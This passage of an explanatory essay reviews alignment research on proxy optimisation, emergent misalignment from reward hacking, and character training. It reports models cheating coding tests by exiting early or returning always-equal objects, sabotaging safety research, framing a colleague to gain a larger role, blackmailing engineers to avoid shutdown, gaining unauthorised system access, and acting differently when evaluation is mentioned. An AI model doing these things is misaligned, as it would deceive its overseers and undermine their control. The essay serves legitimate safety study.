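Suppose p_att is one in a million. The proof deals all the outcomes at random into a million groups and then draws one group, whose members are the attainable outcomes. The designer can't know which group it will be, so the outcome that the proxy ranks highest must be safe in most of the million groups. For one group, making that outcome safe with probability V takes at least

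d = V log₂(V / p_safe) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V) / (1 − p_safe))

bits of information about which outcomes are safe. This is a KL divergence, measured in bits instead of nats. The outcomes are independent, so information about one group is no help with another, and the requirements add up:

information needed ≥ d / p_att.

If one outcome in a thousand is safe and the designer wants a safe result 90% of the time, d is 8.5 bits and the total is 8.5 million bits. The general theorem has the same form, except that the safety threshold replaces V, the primordial value plus half its standard deviation replaces p_safe, and the attainability of the most easily attained outcome replaces p_att.

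The designer needs a long list of safe outcomes, because any one of them may be impossible. On average, the agent has to go through 1/p_att of them before it finds one it can bring about.

The requirement in this example is not prohibitive. It is about a megabyte, roughly the text of a long novel, and developers already train models on trillions of words, many of them about what people want. If the attainability were one in a trillion, the requirement would be about a terabyte.

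Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for a coding agent, whose outcomes are long records of prompts, data and logs. Specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. But d measures the information needed to pick out a safe outcome, which depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long the records are. If one record in a thousand is safe, picking out a safe one takes about ten bits. The terabyte estimate holds only if almost every detail of a record affects its safety.

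### Testing the assumptions

The assumption that rewards are independent across outcomes is the least realistic. Someone who learns that a blackout in one city is bad has learned something about blackouts in other cities. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which all outcomes in a cluster have the same reward and rewards are independent between clusters. The bound in this version depends on the chance that an agent can bring about some outcome in a given cluster.

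They argue that this barely helps, because similar outcomes are probably about equally attainable. At one extreme, if one outcome in a cluster is impossible, so are all the others, and the bound stays at 8.5 million bits. At the other extreme, if a cluster contains ten million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the agent can almost certainly bring about at least one, and the bound falls to about 8.5 bits.

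Real goals probably lie between these extremes. The goal "the grid keeps running much as it does today" covers a vast number of possible records, and people have good reason to think some are attainable. Every version of "a cure for every cancer, with no serious side effects" may be impossible. The theorem is therefore more worrying for goals that take the world far from its present state, and those are the goals people would most want a superintelligent agent to pursue.

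The proof also depends on the designer fixing the objective before the agent learns about the world. Marklund and colleagues see continual learning of human preferences as a promising alternative. The designer could give feedback while watching the agent act, and the agent could ask about outcomes it was unsure of and learn from its surroundings what people want. In the toy case, an agent that first reported which outcomes were attainable would need guidance on only one group, so the bound would fall from 8.5 million bits to 8.5 bits.

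That saving requires an agent that reports honestly, waits for an answer and accepts a changed objective. Omohundro's argument suggests that a goal-directed system may have reasons to resist such a change. People also have to understand the options well enough to judge them before the agent does something irreversible. Marklund and colleagues leave open when continual updating would prevent catastrophe.

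Finally, the theorem applies to an agent that knows its environment and maximises the proxy perfectly. Developers usually stop training early and then deploy a model with fixed weights, which does not explicitly maximise anything. Marklund and colleagues say such a model might still behave as if it were pursuing an objective, and they leave the conditions for its safety to future work. They write that their results apply to any objective that modern AI development produces. Even if that is right, a catastrophe also requires a system that pursues the objective as far as possible.

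### Goldilocks' Law

Marklund and colleagues prove that fully optimising a proxy with too little information is worse than leaving the agent useless, and that a little optimisation can be better than none. They call this combination *Goldilocks' Law*. They start from the policies that look best without any information about the world or the designer's preferences, then reweight them exponentially, using expected proxy reward as the score. The optimisation pressure λ replaces 1/β in the earlier formula, so at λ = 0 the agent picks one of the starting policies at random.

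The theorem says that, however few bits the designer may supply, some proxy within that limit and some λ above zero give a better average result than the starting policies. The proof uses a proxy equal to η times the true reward plus random noise. A small η keeps the information as low as required. When λ is close to zero, the average true value rises at the rate

η × (average variance of true value among the starting policies).

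This is positive as long as some starting policies are sometimes better than others. For example, if half of them have a true value of 0.4 and half have 0.6, the variance is 0.01. With η = 0.1, the average true value starts at 0.5 and at first rises by about 0.001 per unit of λ.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests, because it shows only that a suitable proxy exists. A developer's actual proxy may not help, and one that tends to rank the starting policies in the wrong order does harm from the first step. The theorem also doesn't show how large the gain is or where it peaks, and in the example the early gain is tiny. A developer who wanted to stop near the peak would still need an independent measure of quality, as with best-of-n.

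### What carries over from best-of-n

Goldilocks' Law predicts the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured with reward models. In both cases, one remedy is to keep the selected behaviour close to a starting distribution, which limits the harm a bad objective can cause. The starting distribution in the theorem is harmless because it is incompetent, but a language model has learned a great deal about the world and may be able to write a workable plan for deceiving a regulator.

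The np bound on rare outputs still holds, but it depends on how often the model proposes them. Suppose a company has a model write 1,000 business plans and carries out the one with the highest predicted profit. A more capable model might propose workable fraud far more often than a weaker one, which would make the search more dangerous even though the company still draws only 1,000 plans. A quantilizer has the same weakness.

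The argument about bits doesn't apply directly to best-of-n sampling, because it concerns an agent that can bring about any attainable outcome. Best-of-n can return only what the base model proposes, and a model trained largely on human writing mostly proposes things that people might do. Most of the outcomes that would score highest under a badly specified objective may never appear among a thousand such plans. This protection weakens when training changes the proposals, or when an agent builds each step on the results of earlier ones.

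A company also can't wait for ten years of profits before choosing among its thousand plans, so it has to choose by a forecast. People who want to improve human welfare have to do the same. Selection on a broad goal at inference therefore always uses a narrower proxy, with the kinds of errors that reward models and world models make. A ten-year forecast can't be checked the way a proof can, and its error could be measured only after the company had carried out the plan.

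## Whether training on narrow targets or broad principles carries over

Training largely determines what a base model proposes, and therefore what best-of-n can select. Suppose a developer rewards a coding model for passing tests, and the model learns to exploit a gap in them by ending each program before the tests can run. It may have learned a trick that helps only on tests like these, or it may have learned to look for a way round any check, or to act more generally like a dishonest person. In that last case, if a company later has the model write 1,000 business plans, more of them could be fraudulent.

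Training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

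### Reward hacking that spreads

Insecure code can hurt someone, so a model might reasonably associate it with malice. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models on harmless cheating instead. They collected over a thousand examples of an assistant gaming the scoring of small tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function, and trained four models to imitate them. The models then gamed new kinds of task. GPT-4.1 also wrote about setting up a dictatorship and tried to avoid shutdown. However, these models copied examples, whereas a model in reinforcement learning has to find a trick that earns reward.

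Anthropic's study came closer to real training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) taught a pretrained model several ways to cheat, either in its instructions or through invented documents. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, taken from Anthropic's production training, that allowed those cheats. One cheat was to exit before any test could fail, and another was to return an object that compares as equal to whatever the test expects.

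The model learned to cheat on code checks, and it also behaved worse on unrelated tests. It cooperated with malicious actors and reasoned about harmful goals. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Preventing the cheating also prevented this wider misbehaviour. Ordinary safety training on chat prompts restored good behaviour in chat but not when the model acted as an agent.

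Adding a single line to the training prompt that presented reward hacking as acceptable reduced final misalignment by 75 to 90%, although the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. This method is called *inoculation prompting*. The model earned almost the same reward and cheated almost as often with and without the line, so the score alone did not determine how far the behaviour spread. The reason may be that permission changes what the cheating implies about the model, just as breaking into a building does not make someone a burglar if the owner wants the locks tested.

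The researchers taught the model about the cheats and chose tasks where cheating was possible. The study therefore shows that reward hacking can spread in realistic tasks, but not how often ordinary training causes it.

### Attempts to repeat the result

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four open models. For comparison, they ran the same training with the cheats disabled. Most of the models learned to cheat, but misalignment followed much less consistently. The table shows the runs in which models learned the cheats from invented documents and then used them in training.

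| Model and run | Average over six tests | Framing a colleague | Average over the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 2.4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 4.2% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 3.8% |

In the test that dominates these averages, the model is a trading assistant. It learns that its firm will expand the AI's role if one more human manager turns out to have broken the rules, and it can invent a violation. A broadly malicious model should have done badly on more of the tests. The result is also weaker for the smaller model, because its misalignment rose slightly even in the comparison run, where the cheats were disabled. The larger model's misalignment rose clearly more than in its comparison run.

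Golechha and colleagues found other differences from Anthropic's study. Training on the documents alone, before any reinforcement learning, raised misalignment in two of the four models. When they combined the documents with hints in the prompt, the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, became less misaligned. They also replaced the original judges, which had counted gibberish and confusion as misaligned. The models may partly explain the weak result, since even training on insecure code raised Olmo 32B's average misalignment by only about 4 percentage points.

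Jose and Stastny (2026) reported a clearer replication in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, and used a version with the loopholes patched as a control. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. With an inoculation prompt, models that cheated scored about as low on misalignment as models that never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues had seen no clear benefit from such prompts, but they ran each wording only once.

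Jose and Stastny then tried giving the model the same message in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that said reward hacking helps developers find and patch flaws. The model came to approve of reward hacking and defended it in debate. Yet after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents. If the documents had no effect, the chance of all four scoring above all five would be 1 in 126. Some of the gap existed before reinforcement learning, but the difference remained when they left out the test mainly responsible for that early gap.

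One possible explanation for the failure is that the model had already linked reward hacking with misbehaviour, presumably from its original training text. The documents used in the experiment didn't break that link and may have strengthened it. Creating a new link was easier. After training on documents that described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, the model reasoned that way about ethical questions much more often once it had learned to reward hack. Learning to reward hack without those documents had no such effect. The effect of a narrow reward on other behaviour therefore seems to depend on what the model already associates with the rewarded behaviour.

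OpenAI researchers got a more ambiguous result when they trained GPT-4o on examples of reward hacking. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the model gave no misaligned answers on their main test. But on the same questions, an internal feature they call a "toxic persona" was more active than in a model trained without the hacking. This higher activity might be an early sign of a problem that the test missed, or it might never affect what the model does.

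These experiments show that reward hacking can spread, but they don't give a rate that applies across models. Such spread may also be less common than published results suggest, because researchers have less reason to write up training runs where it didn't happen.

### Misbehaviour that returns with a cue

Inoculation can make cheating depend on the prompt. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models trained with an extra prompt line stating that the test would pass if they did the task without errors. They cheated nearly 100% of the time when the prompt included that line and almost never when it didn't.

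Dubiński and colleagues found that a model that behaves well on ordinary questions can still misbehave when a prompt merely resembles its training data. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat. It gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when they asked for answers to the same questions in the form of a Python string. Further training on 10,000 harmless conversations did not fully remove the effect in models that had first learned to write insecure code.

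Cues unrelated to cheating can also trigger misalignment. Another version of GPT-4o was trained on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. After inoculation prompting, sentences with the same form as the prompt used in training could trigger misbehaviour even if they meant the opposite. The effect was generally weaker when the model learned from its own outputs or from examples with written reasoning, as it would in reinforcement learning.

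Repeated sampling makes these cues more important. The chance that ten independent answers include at least one misaligned answer is about 4% when the rate per answer is 0.4%, and 92% when it is 22.3%. A developer who measures the rate only on ordinary questions could badly underestimate how many misaligned answers a large pool of coding answers contains.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites Anthropic's reports that it used inoculation prompting to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The paper also cites evidence that the method protects only partly against reward hacking in reinforcement learning, and that some of its benefit comes from having any fixed prompt in training, whatever the prompt means. The Qwen experiment can't separate the effect of the extra line's meaning from the effect of having a fixed prompt, because it compared the line only with no line.

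The reward model that chooses among candidates can have the same problem. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that the effects of narrow harmful training also spread in reward models, without much loss of general ability. A developer could then see a normal score on a standard benchmark and unknowingly use the model to select bad answers on subjects that the harmful training never covered.

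### Training on reasons and principles

Good behaviour might spread in the same way. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. Earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid shutdown. The main test averaged results across three kinds of scenario, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Starting from Claude Sonnet 4, they compared the effects of several sets of training examples.

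| Training examples | Size (tokens) | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

A model may learn little from correct behaviour alone. Every example in the first set portrayed an AI turning down a temptation very similar to those in the test, but misaligned actions fell by only a third. Explaining the reasons for that behaviour helped far more.

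Training on dilemmas like the test and training on the advice both almost eliminated misaligned actions on the test. On a separate automated audit, which covered a wider range of behaviour, the dilemmas did not reduce misalignment, while the advice did better with a twenty-eighth as much text. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on dilemmas like the test, shows how Goodhart's law applies to a safety test. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the scenarios, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas.

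To make these examples, Claude wrote a first answer and then rewrote it with the relevant part of Anthropic's published constitution in view. When the researchers left out the rewriting but kept the subject of the advice, the rate of misaligned actions rose from about 1% to 19%, nearly as high as with no training. So the experiment supports training on carefully reasoned examples more strongly than training on broad subject matter in general.

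Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs that behave admirably, neither of which described the test scenarios. The best mixture of the two cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The researchers do not claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in tasks that reward it, so a model's good general character may not survive training with a bad enough incentive.

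OpenAI has found a similar spread using reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, added to training a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction. The resulting model beat one trained with the same amount of computation on 44 of 53 benchmarks, though many of the benchmarks measure related things and so amount to fewer than 53 separate tests. Rewarding good behaviour only in conversations about health also reduced reward hacking and deception elsewhere, which is stronger evidence of spread.

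The model also held up better when the researchers later trained it to give bad medical advice, particularly on tests outside health. But the comparison model in this experiment had no reinforcement learning, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary reinforcement learning might provide some of the same protection.

Other attempts to teach good behaviour hardly carried over. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) compares a model trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well with one trained on the same number about AIs that choose badly. The first did better on multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents. The two were mostly indistinguishable on realistic conversations and agent tasks, and the second behaved better on one benchmark. In conversation, both did at least as well as a model trained on neither set, perhaps because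 each set made the subject of alignment more prominent.

These documents showed AIs making choices in particular scenarios, whereas Anthropic's described a whole character and the reasons for its conduct. That may explain the different results, although the two companies also used different models and later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that such descriptions matter. In their experiments, two models given identical alignment training ended up with different values, depending on which description of intended behaviour their earlier training text had discussed.

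Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, was less optimistic in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, whose first attempts failed in the same way before they found examples that worked. But Lindsey's assessment suggests that seven months later, the successful methods had not made broad generalisation routine.

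### Rules and values in developers' documents

Developers now publish long descriptions of how they want models to behave that combine firm rules with broader values. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls its Model Spec a formal framework for model behaviour. In October 2026 it reorganised the Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. The company's firm boundaries still apply, and the model is meant to use judgement guided by the values in cases its instructions don't cover.

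Microsoft's draft code, from September 2026, puts more weight on a fixed order of priorities. It ranks human control above finishing a task, so a model should fail a task that it can complete only by working around the rules. The draft thus limits what a model may do to raise its score. A coding agent that followed the draft would report that it couldn't pass a faulty test, instead of editing the test.

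Such a ranking addresses a problem developers have seen in practice. In the summer of 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had published a constitution for Claude months earlier, so having such a document doesn't prevent this behaviour.

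The documents are evidence of what developers want and, if developers use them in training, of what that training rewards, but not of what a model aims for. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect its ideals. A model can also learn the documents' contents without adopting them. Kutasov and colleagues found that their trained models gave different answers about what Claude believes and about what they themselves believe.

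### Telling a goal from a habit

All of these experiments measured behaviour, which can carry over without any goal behind it. As long as the same trick keeps working, a model that repeats it out of habit on similar prompts behaves just like one that aims to score highly.

To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change the consequences of an action while keeping the prompt as similar as possible. The table shows what three explanations predict for a model that has learned to exit programs early to pass tests.

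| Change to the task | Habit of exiting early | Aim of scoring highly | Aim of gaining influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exiting early now scores zero, and the model knows it | Often still exits early | Stops | Stops, if a low score would cost it influence |
| Only an unfamiliar cheat can raise the score | Rarely finds it | Looks for it | Looks for it, if a high score brings influence |
| A high score leads to the model's replacement | Still exits early | Still tries to score highly | Avoids a high score |

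The test of whether models would frame a colleague could use the same kind of control. Olmo 7B framed the colleague 65% of the time when its own role would grow as a result. If it invented violations just as often when it had nothing to gain, the desire for a larger role would be a poor explanation. A goal would be a much more plausible explanation if the rate rose with the size of the gain across many differently worded scenarios.

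Researchers could also test whether a model has learned a habit or a goal by giving it a larger search budget. A model with a habit should mostly repeat its known tricks, while a model with a goal should try new methods after the old ones fail. Researchers would still need to compare the result with performance on honest tasks of similar difficulty, because a weak model may have a goal but fail to find new ways to reach it.

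The cues found by Dubiński and colleagues are evidence against a single hidden goal in their models. A model hiding its goal would have little reason to reveal it whenever someone mentioned a fishing trip. Separate habits, or separate characters that different prompts bring out, explain the cues better. Other training may still produce something more consistent.

More capable models are harder to test in this way because they may work out what the experimenter is looking for. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a model that responded to almost any question related to reward by speculating at length about the purpose of the test. It reasoned through several levels of what the researchers would want it to think they wanted, and this reasoning could support nearly any interpretation. Golechha and colleagues saw a related effect in one of their misaligned models,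 which behaved better when the prompt mentioned an evaluation than when the prompt told it to act well, although the samples were small.

Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. His team is therefore working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly. To identify a goal with such a method, researchers would have to find something inside the model that tracks the outcome as the consequences change, and show that altering it changes which actions the model chooses.
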